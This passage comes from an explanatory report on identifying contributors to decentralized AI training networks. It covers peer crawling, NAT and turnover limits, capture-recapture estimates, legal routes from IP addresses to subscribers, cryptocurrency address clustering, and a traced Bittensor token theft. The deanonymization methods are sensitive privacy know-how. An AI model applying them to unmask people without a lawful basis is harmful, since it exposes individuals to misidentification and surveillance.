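3. It adds every new address to a queue, queries that peer too, and continues until the queue is empty.
4. A second program tests the addresses. It checks whether the port accepts a connection and, where the network allows, whether the software behind it answers a greeting in the right protocol.

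Step 2 depends on the network. A Bitcoin peer returns up to 1,000 addresses, chosen partly at random, and returns the same addresses to repeated requests for 24 hours. Ethereum, Polkadot and many others use Kademlia, the same type of DHT as BitTorrent. A Kademlia peer sorts the peers it knows into buckets according to how many leading bits their IDs share with its own. About half the peers in the network have IDs that differ from its own in the first bit and belong in one bucket, a quarter belong in the next, and so on. Each bucket holds a limited number of entries. The crawler sends queries aimed at one bucket after another until it has copied the entries in all of them.

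Kiffer and colleagues call an address active on a given day if it passed any of their tests that day. The gap between the number of addresses they discovered and the number that were active varied greatly.

| Network | Addresses discovered | Active addresses | Share of active network in a typical peer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 257,019 | 11,309 | 1.2% |
| Ethereum (newer discovery system) | 80,797 | 21,685 | 0.7% |
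| Polkadot | 9,386 | 9,151 | 0.8% |
| Filecoin | 417 | 411 | 19% |
| Celestia | 144 | 138 | 37% |

In Bitcoin, a median of about 96% of the addresses that peers passed on did not respond at all. The median was far lower in Polkadot, Filecoin and Celestia, because their peers keep mostly live contacts in their tables.

An open port is also weak evidence that a machine is a peer. In a separate experiment, Kiffer and colleagues tried Bitcoin's usual port on every IPv4 address. They connected to 428,751 machines, but only 9,093 answered as Bitcoin nodes. Many of the rest were web servers.

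The last column of the table shows how much of the network an observer learns from one peer. In Celestia, a single reply can reveal over a third of the network. Finding every active address in Bitcoin would take 1,278 replies even if the observer knew the best peers to ask. A real crawler doesn't know this in advance, so it needs more.

The network changes during collection. In every network that Kiffer and colleagues crawled, more than 90% of the addresses active on a typical day were still active the next day, but fewer remained active over longer periods. Ethereum's newer discovery system kept only about 80% over a week, and fewer than half of Bitcoin's addresses stayed active throughout a 16-day period. Some of this turnover is only apparent, because a home connection that gets a new IP address looks like one departure and one arrival.

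A fast crawl limits the problem. For *An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026), Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues crawled the file-storage network IPFS 360 times in April 2026. Each crawl took under seven minutes and found an average of 8,166 nodes that the team could reach and fully query. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023) reported 25,772 IPFS peers per crawl, but only the 17,991 that were crawlable should be compared with the 2026 result. The 2023 study also found that each peer advertised an average of 1.82 public addresses, so counting addresses would have overstated the number of peers.

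### Why crawls miss peers behind NAT

A home router with NAT normally forwards incoming data only if a machine inside the home opened the connection. A crawler always opens the connection from outside, so the router discards its request, even though the peer behind the router may be taking part through connections it opened. Kiffer and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

In IPFS such a peer can be missing from the crawl altogether. Nodes that use the DHT without storing part of it run as clients, and other nodes do not list clients in their routing tables. An observer can still see clients by running an ordinary node and waiting for them to connect, as *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025) explains. This method misses any client that never connects to the observer's node.

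Nobody has a firm figure for the number of unreachable nodes in these networks. Kiffer and colleagues cite earlier estimates that Bitcoin has twice as many unreachable nodes as reachable ones. *On the Estimation of the Number of Unreachable Peers* (2021) estimated that there were about 14,000 a day in 2016. It also discusses a 2017 measurement that used more than 100 nodes to receive connections and found at least 155,000 unreachable peers in each six-hour period. Most of those were mobile devices that connected only briefly, so the estimates differ partly because they count different things as peers.

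Which peers an observer can find also depends on where it connects from. Kiffer and colleagues ran everything from one Amazon data centre in Virginia, and some peers may refuse connections from cloud companies.

A crawl can also pick up peers from other networks, because several networks may share one directory. Bitcoin Cash shares one with two related currencies, and many services built on Ethereum's technology share another. In *A Place for Everyone vs Everyone in its Place*, Li, Zhang and Gong (2025) found that more than three-quarters of connection attempts in Ethereum's shared network reached nodes of some other service. A crawler can tell which peers belong to the target network only by greeting them in that network's protocol.

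### Estimating how many peers a crawl missed

Two crawls together can give an idea of how many peers both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals: they catch and tag some, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a tag. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. If the first sample has n₁ members, the second has n₂, and n₁₂ are in both, the estimated population is

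N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose one crawl of a training network finds 60 peers and a second finds 50, with 40 in common. The second crawl found two-thirds of the first crawl's peers. If it also found two-thirds of all the peers, the network has 75. The two crawls found 70 different peers between them, so about five appeared in neither. Chance alone could shift the estimated total by about three in either direction.

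This works only under fairly strict assumptions. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) states the main one, that each crawl catches each peer independently and with the same probability. Unreachable peers violate this assumption, and the formula leaves them out because it estimates only the number of peers that the crawls could catch. If the network has another 25 peers behind NAT that no crawl can find, all three inputs stay the same and the estimate is still 75, although the true number is 100.

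Peers that are merely hard to reach cause a milder version of the same error. Suppose a network has 100 peers, and each crawl has a 90% chance of finding any given peer in one half and a 20% chance in the other half. On average, two crawls find 55 peers each and have 42.5 in common, which gives an estimate of about 71 peers. The overlap is large because both crawls find mostly the same easy-to-reach peers, so the observer underestimates how many are missing.

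Turnover has the opposite effect. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) notes that the method applies to closed networks, where no peers join or leave between samples. If ten of the 40 common peers restart with new IDs before the second crawl, the overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 100, even though the number of machines hasn't changed. Running the two crawls close together reduces this error but not the error caused by NAT.

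Wang and Kangasharju showed that a small number of crawls can miss many nodes. They took 20 simultaneous samples of the same small slice of BitTorrent's DHT. Merging two samples gave about 4,000 different nodes, while merging all 20 gave at least 5,500. Earlier researchers had merged two crawls and scaled the result up to the whole network, which would have left out more than a quarter of the nodes, judging by the 20-sample count.

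### What carries over to training networks

These measurements all come from file sharing, storage and blockchains. How well they apply to a training run depends on how its peers exchange data.

The closest match is a network built on Hivemind, the library behind Node0 and RL Swarm. According to Hivemind's documentation, a new peer needs the address of only one peer already in the DHT. Each peer's address includes an IP address, a port and a peer ID, so an observer can link the machine to a persistent account. Peers can also store entries under a common key, and any peer that looks up this key receives all of them. If a run registers its members this way, one lookup could replace a crawl, much like a request to a BitTorrent tracker.

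Hivemind networks also have the NAT problem. The documentation recommends a client mode for peers behind restrictive firewalls. A peer in this mode uses the DHT but does not announce that others can connect to it. An experimental option uses public IPFS nodes to help peers find each other. With this option, most of the nodes a peer contacts may not be involved in training.

In Agora and Psyche, an observer must be admitted to the run before collecting any addresses. A single peer in Pluralis-8B would normally have seen the addresses from only one stage.

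Neither Covenant-72B, whose peers exchanged updates through online storage, nor INTELLECT-2 had a swarm to crawl. The updates in Covenant-72B were good proof of participation but had no IP addresses attached, whereas BitTorrent's lists contain many addresses and little proof that anyone using them took part.

Where a DHT exists, the small size of training runs makes it much easier for an observer to collect peers' addresses. In a Kademlia network of 60 peers with room for 20 in each bucket, around 30 peers are eligible for the 20 places in a given peer's largest bucket. Nearly all the others fit into the remaining buckets, so one full table contains about 50 of the 60. Two or three tables would probably reveal every peer that others list. In IPFS, the tables of the nodes that Ramirez and colleagues ran averaged 169 peers, which would be enough for most training runs so far.

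An observer of a small run also has little reason to rely on an unchecked list of peers. Connecting directly to every peer in a BitTorrent index takes a lot of resources, but connecting to 60 machines every few minutes takes almost none.

Small runs have two drawbacks for observers. First, a single false entry among 25 peers distorts the result by 4%, and that entry may be the one that somebody investigates. Second, an observer who joins the run is easier to spot. Chothia and colleagues identified monitors in busy swarms by their odd behaviour, and a training network's operator has far fewer machines to check.

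### Signs of a false entry

A list can include addresses that have no working peer, for several reasons. The table shows the usual signs and checks that would help tell the causes apart.

| What the observer finds | Possible causes | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing answers at the address | The peer has left; NAT or a firewall blocks the request | The age of the entry, and whether the peer keeps renewing it |
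| Something answers, but not in the network's protocol | The address now belongs to another machine; someone planted it | A protocol greeting, repeated at different times |
| A peer answers with a different peer ID | A restart with a new key; a reassigned or planted address | A connection in which the peer proves that it holds the listed key |
| One address appears with many peer IDs | A shared connection, a VPN, or one contributor with several machines | Ports and times of activity; provider records |
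| The peer connects but never submits work | A monitor, a service run by the operator, or a faulty machine | Records of submitted work over many rounds |

Age is the easiest of these to check. Entries in Hivemind's DHT have an expiry time, so a list from such a network should be fairly fresh if the expiry times are short. An address on the Bittensor chain may be much older, but the chain records when the miner published it. An observer who saves a list should save the time with it, because an address on it may have a different user an hour later.

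Planted addresses are easier to expose in many training networks than they were in BitTorrent, because these networks derive each peer ID from a public key. A peer can prove during the connection that it holds the matching secret key, which a printer whose address somebody had entered in the directory could not do. An address that passes this check could still belong to a relay that forwards traffic to a peer elsewhere.

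The hardest false entries to recognise are machines that are in the network but do not train. Le Blond and colleagues found more than a thousand suspected monitors among the 10,000 addresses that looked most active. An observer can test for this better in training networks, because peers have to submit work and some networks publish the results. The observer may have to wait, however, because a new peer may spend a long time downloading the model before it submits anything. A peer whose updates the validator leaves out of the model, as often happened in Covenant-72B, may also have been training.

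## Getting from an IP address to a person or company

An observer who has connected to a peer, checked its key and watched it submit work knows that its IP address is not one of the false entries common in peer lists, but does not yet know who runs the peer. Some organisation holds the block of addresses that includes this one, and it has usually assigned the address to a customer, who may let other people use it. The remaining steps depend on whether the peer runs on a home connection, a rented machine or an organisation's own network.

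### What anyone can look up

Five regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses and publish who holds them. A lookup returns the internet provider for a home connection, usually the cloud company for a rented server, and the organisation itself for a university or large firm that holds its own block. An investigator therefore learns whom to ask next, but rarely the name of a private contributor.

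Registration records can also fail to show who is behind an IP address. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), in a lawsuit against Meta described below, mentions a range of addresses registered to a Hawaiian non-profit. The plaintiffs could not locate its street address or find any public information about its supposed director.

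Geolocation companies such as MaxMind estimate where an IP address is and who operates it. Their estimates are fairly reliable for the country, less so for the city, and not precise enough to identify a house. In 2016, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that when MaxMind could tell only that an address was in the United States, it assigned the address to a default point on a Kansas farm. More than 600 million addresses were assigned to that point, and police officers and angry strangers had been turning up at the farm for years.

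When a contributor rents a machine, even a correct location for its IP address is only the machine's location. Pluralis' *Agora Client* guide tells contributors to rent in North America, because the network rejects machines with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds or more to the other peers. A contributor in Seoul who follows this advice could appear to be in Oregon. The delay reveals little about location, because light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a machine with an 80-millisecond round trip could be up to 8,000 kilometres away.

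### Home connections

The internet provider knows the subscriber's name, postal address and payment details, and its logs show which line had which IP address at what time. Many home IP addresses change occasionally, so a request to the provider has to include the time of the observation and its time zone. If an observer writes down 23:30 without saying whether this is California time or UTC, the provider may look up an hour when another household had the address.

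Under carrier-grade NAT, an IP address and an exact time are not enough to identify a customer. A provider that is short of addresses gives many customers the same public address at once and tells their connections apart by port, a number from 0 to 65,535. If it reserves a block of 1,000 ports for each customer, around 64 households can share one address. An observer who recorded only the address and the time then has an anonymity set of around 64 households. Recording the port as well reduces the set to one. Other providers assign ports connection by connection and may reuse one within minutes, so the recorded time has to be accurate to the second.

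The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has recommended since 2011 that servers log the source port and accurate time of each connection, but many log only the address. For a network like Covenant-72B, whose peers uploaded files to online storage, an address in the storage company's logs might therefore be useless for identifying any contributor behind carrier-grade NAT.

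Shared addresses are less often a problem in a crawl. A peer that answers a crawler is probably not behind carrier-grade NAT, so it has a public address to itself or shares one only with its household. Networks like Psyche are an exception because their software helps peers connect through carrier-grade NAT, so the observer has to save the port that the connection actually used.

The provider's records of which customer had which IP address may no longer exist when somebody asks for them. The United States has no general law that sets how long internet providers must keep these records, so each company decides. France requires a year. In a dispute before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, copyright holders accused the provider Frontier of destroying evidence that included its IP address assignment records.

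American criminal investigators can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, without a search warrant. A private party has to sue first, usually by filing against an unnamed "John Doe" and asking the court for permission to subpoena the internet provider before the normal exchange of evidence begins. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Doe* (Eastern District of New York, 2019), for instance, a film producer asked to subpoena the provider Optimum. Judges often attach conditions. In another New York case with the same name, the judge let the subscriber remain anonymous for the time being, gave the provider 60 days to notify the subscriber, and barred the producer from opening settlement talks before serving the complaint.

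Film companies can use this route because copying a film without permission is unlawful. Lending a GPU to a training run is normally lawful, so a rival or journalist has no claim to put in a complaint. A copyright holder who alleged that a run trained on pirated books might have a claim, and so might a prosecutor investigating a sanctions violation.

### Rented machines

A cloud company can usually tell which customer had an IP address at a given time, because it bills customers for the machines they use. It tends to keep billing records for years, since tax law requires companies to keep invoices. It also normally logs the addresses customers sign in from, and one of those may be a customer's home connection. If the name in the billing records is false, an investigator can try to trace a sign-in address instead.

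GPU marketplaces add another party. On Vast.ai, individual hosts rent out their own machines. Looking up a machine's address may lead to the host's internet provider, which would name the host in response to a subpoena. The host supplied the hardware but may not know what it was computing. The marketplace has the renter's account. According to Pluralis, the marketplace also connects the port that Agora uses inside the rented machine to a random port on the host's public address. Several renters can share one host's address, so the port helps distinguish them here too.

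A customer record reveals more if the company checked it. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have followed.

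A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A data centre operator has to find out where its large customers are based to know whether it needs a licence. This is different from a duty to check the identity of everyone who rents a GPU, and it is less clear how far an operator must go to verify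 what customers tell it.

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions in 2022 that require data centres and cloud, virtual-server and VPN providers to record customers' validated names and addresses, the IP addresses they use and their reason for renting. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. A peer running on a machine rented from an Indian data centre could therefore be easier to trace than one on the same machine in the United States.

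### An organisation's own network

When a university or company holds its own address block, the public registry lists the organisation. Identifying who within the organisation ran the peer requires internal records, such as logs of which device had which internal address. On a shared GPU cluster, the scheduling software usually records which user account started each job and on which machine. These records are better evidence than most internet providers could supply.

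The organisation may answer if asked, especially if it joined the run openly. If it does not, an outsider needs the same kind of subpoena as for a provider. The main uncertainty is whether the organisation approved the work or an employee or student used its machines without permission. Its address block may also include guest networks or public services, so its name in the registry does not prove that one of its people was using the address.

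| Where the peer runs | Who can link the address to a customer or user | How long the link lasts | What releases it | Who may be mistaken for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home connection | Internet provider | Up to the provider in the US; a year in France | Subpoena, or a request under national law | A relative or landlord who pays the bill |
| Rented machine | Cloud company or GPU marketplace | Often years for billing; login records vary | The same kind of order, sometimes through a foreign court | The machine's owner, a reseller or a false name |
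| Organisation's network | The organisation's own IT staff | Up to the organisation | Its consent, or a subpoena | The organisation, if one member acted alone |

### Which case is likeliest

There seems to be no published count of how many training peers run in homes, but there are good figures for blockchains. Kiffer and colleagues sorted the active addresses in 15 peer networks by whether they belonged to hosting companies or internet providers. Hosting companies had the majority in 14, and their median share was 76%.

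| Network | Hosting companies | Internet providers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 98% | 2% |
| Solana | 96% | 4% |
| Celestia | 78% | 20% |
| Bitcoin | 53% | 46% |
| Filecoin | 41% | 51% |

These shares probably exaggerate the role of hosting companies, because crawls miss many home peers behind NAT. They are still useful for comparing networks. Nearly half of the reachable peers in Bitcoin, whose software runs on an ordinary computer, use an internet provider's address, compared with almost none in Solana, which needs powerful machines.

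Most training networks are closer to Solana. A Covenant-72B peer needs at least eight B200 GPUs, and Nvidia's own server with eight of them draws up to about 14 kilowatts, roughly what eight ordinary American household circuits can deliver. Such peers are rarely in homes, so the record that identifies the operator is a cloud company's customer file or an organisation's own logs. The same applies to the groups with 64 H100s that Nous Research invited to join Psyche.

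In runs on consumer cards, it is harder to tell whether contributors are using home machines or rented ones. Node0 was built for these cards, and many of its 1,700 GPUs may well have been in people's homes. Agora also accepts a consumer card, the RTX 4090, but Pluralis warns that a residential-grade uplink is not enough, because each machine needs at least 200 megabits per second. Some homes with fibre connections reach that speed, but the requirement pushes contributors towards rented machines. An address in an internet provider's block doesn't show that the contributor owns the machine, since a marketplace host may be renting it out from home.

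### What courts make of a subscriber's name

The leading American decision on the last step is *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Project DisCo's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018) recounts that the owner of a film sent 400 notices to an IP address in Portland, Oregon, without getting a reply. The owner then sued the unknown holder of the address and obtained the subscriber's name from Comcast. The subscriber ran an adult foster care home, where other people could have used the connection. The court held that being the registered subscriber does not by itself support a reasonable inference that someone is the infringer, and that a plaintiff must allege "something more".

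Later courts have looked for the extra evidence in how the connection was used. The order in the Meta case lists examples. One judge let a case proceed because the downloads included material related to the defendant's career, and another because the downloads matched the defendant's interests on social media. A third judge found that prolonged use of an IP address was not enough evidence against a 75-year-old with basic computer skills who lived in an apartment complex.

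Training offers less of this kind of evidence because the coordinator usually chooses the data, so it doesn't reflect the contributor's tastes. Ownership of suitable hardware would be more useful. Few internet subscribers have ever bought a data-centre GPU, so one who has is much more likely to be the contributor.

The EU's Court of Justice has mostly dealt with the earlier question of when a provider may hand over a subscriber's name. In *Mircom* (2021), a company with rights in adult films wanted the Belgian provider Telenet to identify the subscribers behind thousands of IP addresses from BitTorrent. The court held that EU data protection law does not in principle forbid a rights holder from systematically recording IP addresses, or a provider from passing on names and postal addresses for a damages claim. The request must be justified, proportionate and not abusive, and national law must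 provide a legal basis for the disclosure.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2024) concerned a French authority that warns subscribers whose connections appear in file-sharing networks. The court allowed the authority to obtain subscribers' identities without a judge's approval in ordinary cases. Providers must keep the address records strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life. A court or independent body must give approval before the authority connects the same person with shared files for a third time, because a list of titles can reveal private interests.

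French law avoids the problem in *Cobbler Nevada* by making subscribers responsible for preventing copyright infringement over their connections. An authority can then act against a subscriber without proving who committed the infringement. Identifying the subscriber establishes who was legally responsible for the connection, but not who controlled the machine.

### Attributing addresses to Meta

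In July 2025, Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media sued Meta, alleging that it had used BitTorrent to download their adult films as training data for AI models. The case concerns data collection rather than a training network, but it is the most prominent recent attempt to attribute peer-to-peer addresses to an AI company.

The producers linked 47 addresses to Meta with the help of MaxMind's data. These accounted for 157 downloads between 2018 and 2025, under 3% of the 6,008 in the complaint. Nearly all the rest came from 2,560 addresses in seven ranges that were not registered to Meta. The producers attributed these to Meta because their activity resembled that of the 47. For example, files with the same word in their names appeared in both groups on the same day. On 27 December 2022, addresses in two of the ranges downloaded *Dragon Wars* and a season of *Dragonball*, while one of Meta's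 own addresses downloaded *Dragon Ball Super Hero*.

Meta's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2025) replied that 157 films in seven years, or about 22 a year, suggested that individuals downloaded them for personal use. Many employees, contractors and visitors use the company's network. Meta also asked why it would hide some downloads behind other companies' addresses while making hundreds of others from addresses anyone could trace to it.

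Judge Eumi Lee rejected the motion on 11 June 2026. Lee concluded that the matching words, simultaneous changes of language and television episodes downloaded out of order made coincidence implausible and supplied the "something more" that *Cobbler Nevada* requires. But a court at this stage takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and the judge called Meta's objections to their methodology premature. The ruling therefore shows that a pattern across addresses can be enough for a lawsuit to proceed, but it does not establish that Meta controlled those addresses.

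A stronger analysis would report how often unrelated groups of addresses with as many downloads share a title word on the same day, because some matches will happen by chance when the lists contain thousands of popular titles. Anyone who links training peers by their timing needs a similar comparison. In Covenant-72B, the protocol set every peer's schedule, so two peers that uploaded at the same times may have had different owners.

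Later evidence is mixed. Van der Sar's TorrentFreak article, *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows*, describes court filings from October 2026. Meta had found several employees who appeared to have viewed or opened the producers' films, but said it had no evidence that they had torrented them or that the activity was connected to AI training. It also said that most of its own addresses in the complaint belonged to a public internet service it had acquired and then phased out in 2019. If so, the registry correctly identified the company, but the people using the addresses were its customers. This could explain early downloads, but not the ones from 2022 and 2023 that the judge cited, unless Meta had kept the service's addresses and used them for something else.

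The subscriber to a home internet connection may not be the person who used it. One connection, with 97 downloads, belonged to the father of a Meta contractor. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that Meta confirmed a former data engineer was behind the connection, so the subscriber's name alone would have identified the wrong family member. Whether the downloads had anything to do with Meta is still in dispute.

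Strike 3 filed a separate lawsuit over the other connection in March 2026. A judge allowed a subpoena to the provider in April, and Strike 3 later told the court that the subscriber was a Meta executive. Meta could not check this until October, when a judge allowed Strike 3 to disclose the name to it. Meta then said that the person had left the company before the alleged downloads, which Strike 3 disputes. Like a link between an address and a household, a link between a person and an employer has to hold on the dates of the activity under investigation.

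### Multiplying the links

An identification is only as good as all its links together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an investigator is 95% sure that the peer was at the address, 80% sure that the provider's record names the right customer, and 70% sure that this customer controlled the peer. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

Each step sounds reasonably safe, but the conclusion is little better than a coin toss.

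This multiplication assumes that the links are independent, meaning an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. But errors often have a common cause. If the observer's clock is wrong, the first link may fail because the peer was no longer at the address, and the second because the provider looked up the wrong hour. The whole chain is more likely to hold than the product suggests when errors tend to coincide like this, and less likely when they tend to fall in different cases. With these three figures, the true value could lie between 0.45 and 0.70. An investigator can avoid the assumption by estimating the second figure only for cases where the first link holds, and the third only for cases where the first two do.

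Seeing the peer repeatedly can raise the total. If it appears on several days at different addresses, and the provider's records lead to the same customer each time, a wrong hour or a clerical error is an unlikely explanation. But repetition does little to strengthen the third link, because a flatmate who ran the peer on Monday probably also ran it on Friday. That link needs a different kind of record, such as a username on the network's dashboard that the customer also uses elsewhere. If such a match is ten times as likely when the customer is the controller as when somebody else is, it raises that link's probability from 70% to about 96%.

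| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Peer to address | Address to customer | Customer to controller | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Several days, same customer each time | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus a matching username | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The second record helps this much only if the investigator found it independently. An investigator who already has a customer's name and searches hundreds of usernames for one that resembles it will probably find a match even if the customer is the wrong person.

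## Tracing wallet addresses and linking them to IP addresses

A contributor who is paid for training leaves a financial trail that an investigator can use in two ways. Following the money may lead to a cryptocurrency exchange that knows its customer's name, in which case the investigator needs no help from an internet provider. The investigator can also try to find the IP address that the wallet's messages came from, but this only links the account to a machine, and the investigator must still link the IP address to a person. Researchers developed both methods on Bitcoin and Ethereum. Nobody seems to have published a test of either on training contributors, although investigators have traced tokens stolen from Bittensor users.

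### Grouping Bitcoin addresses

A Bitcoin user can have any number of addresses, and wallet software often creates a new one for each payment. Tracing therefore starts with clustering, or grouping addresses that appear to have the same controller. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole et al., 2013) applied two clustering rules to the whole Bitcoin blockchain as of April 2013, which contained 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses.

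The common-input rule, which came from earlier researchers, groups addresses that fund the same payment. A Bitcoin wallet holds separate sums, and a large payment may have to combine several of them. If a payment draws on addresses A and B, somebody had to sign it with the secret keys of both, so the same user probably controls both. If another payment draws on B and C, then C joins the group too. This rule reduced the 12 million addresses to at most 6.6 million users.

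The change rule is riskier. Bitcoin does not let a user spend only part of a sum, so someone who has 5 bitcoins at one address and owes a shop 2 must spend all 5. The shop gets 2, and nearly 3 come back as change, usually to an address that the wallet software has just created. If exactly one of the receiving addresses has never appeared on the blockchain before, it is probably the change address and belongs in the sender's group.

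At first, this rule labelled over 4 million addresses as change addresses. Such addresses should receive money only once, so the team estimated the error rate by counting how many received money again later, which was 13%. Most of these had been used to bet on gambling sites that pay winnings back to the same address. Allowing for this, and waiting a week before labelling an address, reduced the rate to 0.17%. The remaining errors still merged the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay, the drug market Silk Road and others into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses. Each link joins two whole groups, so a single false link can merge the addresses of thousands of people. Excluding more of the doubtful cases left about 3.4 million clusters.

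To put names to clusters of addresses, Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, mining pools, shops and gambling sites, and noted which addresses the other side used. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses, and clustering extended the labels to 1.8 million. Most of the labels were company names. An exchange controls the addresses where it keeps its customers' money, so a cluster labelled with its name can hold the funds of many thousands of people.

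### Blockchains that use accounts

Ethereum, Solana and Bittensor record balances in accounts. A payment normally comes from one account and leaves the rest of the balance there, so there are no combined inputs and no change. *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020), a survey, cites work showing that neither of the Bitcoin rules applies to Ethereum. Some of the linking is already done in training networks, though, because a contributor usually collects rewards in one lasting account. Bittensor also lists which coldkey owns each hotkey, so an investigator only has to work out which coldkeys belong to the same participant.

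The source of an account's first funds is one clue to who controls it. A Bittensor contributor has to pay TAO, the network's token, to register a hotkey, so the contributor's coldkey must have received some TAO beforehand. Two coldkeys that received their first TAO from the same private wallet probably have the same controller, or controllers who know each other. The clue is weak if the TAO came from an exchange, because exchanges send withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same few wallets.

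The money's destination is usually more informative. An exchange gives each customer a personal deposit address, so that it knows whose balance to credit, and later moves the money to its main wallet. In an example from *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020), a customer sent about 174.66 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a deposit address at Binance. About 110 blocks later, Binance moved almost exactly the same amount to its main wallet. If two accounts send money to the same deposit address, they are probably both paying into one customer's exchange account.

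Exchanges do not publish lists of deposit addresses, so investigators infer them from payment patterns. *Tutela* (2022) describes an open-source tool for checking one's own privacy on Ethereum. The tool searches for a payment to an unknown address that is followed shortly by a payment of nearly the same amount from there to a known exchange wallet. The 2020 survey reports that Victor compared this rule with two others and found it the most effective. One of the others groups accounts that take part in the same token giveaway, and the second links an account to one that it authorises to spend its tokens.

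The rule can still fail in a way that matters for training. If a GPU owner asks renters to pay into the owner's deposit address at an exchange, the rule would group all the renters with the owner, although the renters have only a supplier in common.

Timing is a weaker clue. If two accounts keep moving their rewards within the same minute, the same script may be controlling both. Timing doesn't help link accounts when the network sets it, as with uploads in Covenant-72B. On Solana, one account can pay the fee for another account's transaction, which is another clue that the two are linked.

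Using the same key on different blockchains can also link a contributor's accounts. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same type of key, so anyone who sees a public key on the Bitcoin blockchain can calculate the matching Ethereum address. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) used this to extend Bitcoin clusters to Ethereum, grouping 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters. Bittensor and Solana normally use other types of keys, so Bitcoin clusters don't transfer to them in this way. But Bittensor keys also work on Polkadot and related blockchains, and anyone who uses one key on several of these shows the same public key on each.

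### From a deposit address to a name

Most large exchanges have to check their customers' identities, typically with a passport or driving licence. An investigator can then get from rewards to a name as follows:

1. The contributor sends rewards from the account that earned them to a deposit address, perhaps through other wallets.
2. The investigator recognises the address as belonging to a particular exchange.
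3. A court or an authority orders the exchange to disclose which customer has this deposit address.
4. The exchange supplies the customer's name and contact details. It may also have a list of the IP addresses from which the customer logged in.

An investigator needs to trace only one payment to an exchange, not all the money. Meiklejohn and colleagues followed the proceeds of seven Bitcoin thefts and saw some of the money from six of them reach exchanges. They stopped there because learning the account holders' names would have required subpoena power.

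A typical contributor should be easier to trace than a thief. Someone who earns rewards openly and sells them every month has no reason to send them to an exchange indirectly, and may use the same deposit address for years. However, a contributor who never sells, or who spends the tokens within the network, may never use an exchange. A private party also faces the same legal barrier to obtaining an exchange's records as to obtaining an internet provider's.

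### The 2024 theft of Bittensor tokens

The best-documented tracing in an AI network tracked stolen tokens. A 2025 complaint in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California (case 2:25-cv-00380) alleges that in May 2024 attackers uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a site from which programmers install packages. The fake version worked like the real one but also sent users' secret keys to the attackers.

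The District Court's November 2025 order gives the alleged loss as 61,793.9 TAO from 32 wallets, worth about $30.3 million. The attackers allegedly emptied 30 of these wallets on 2 July 2024. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reported that the foundation behind Bittensor had also traced the July theft to a malicious upload. The Block valued that theft at $8 million, and the complaint at about $15 million. The difference probably reflects changes in the price of TAO, so the number of tokens is a more reliable measure.

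The complaint describes the route of the money in some detail:

1. The attackers moved much of the TAO across a bridge, a service that converts tokens from one blockchain into equivalents on another, and exchanged it there for ether and a token tied to the dollar.
2. They sent most of the proceeds of the June theft to dozens of deposit addresses at exchanges including Binance, WhiteBit, HTX and KuCoin. About 20 of the addresses were at an exchange called eXch, and 11 of those received almost exactly 5 ether each.
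3. They sent about 1,205 ether from the June theft through Railgun, a service that hides the details of transactions. The plaintiff's investigators say they picked up most of it again on the other side.
4. In July, 19,395 of the 32,395 stolen TAO went to deposit addresses at KuCoin and MEXC. The investigators lost track of the rest in Railgun.

The complaint puts the loss from the June theft at about $13 million, but the listed destinations add up to about $9.7 million. The judge noted that the complaint does not explain the difference.

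In February 2025, the judge allowed the plaintiff to subpoena ten exchanges for the names, street addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses of the people linked to the deposit addresses. Customers had 14 days to object. The judge refused to let the plaintiff demand identity documents or transaction histories at that early stage. The judge also refused to freeze the money, partly because Binance pools many customers' funds in shared wallets, so a freeze could have affected people who had nothing to do with the theft.

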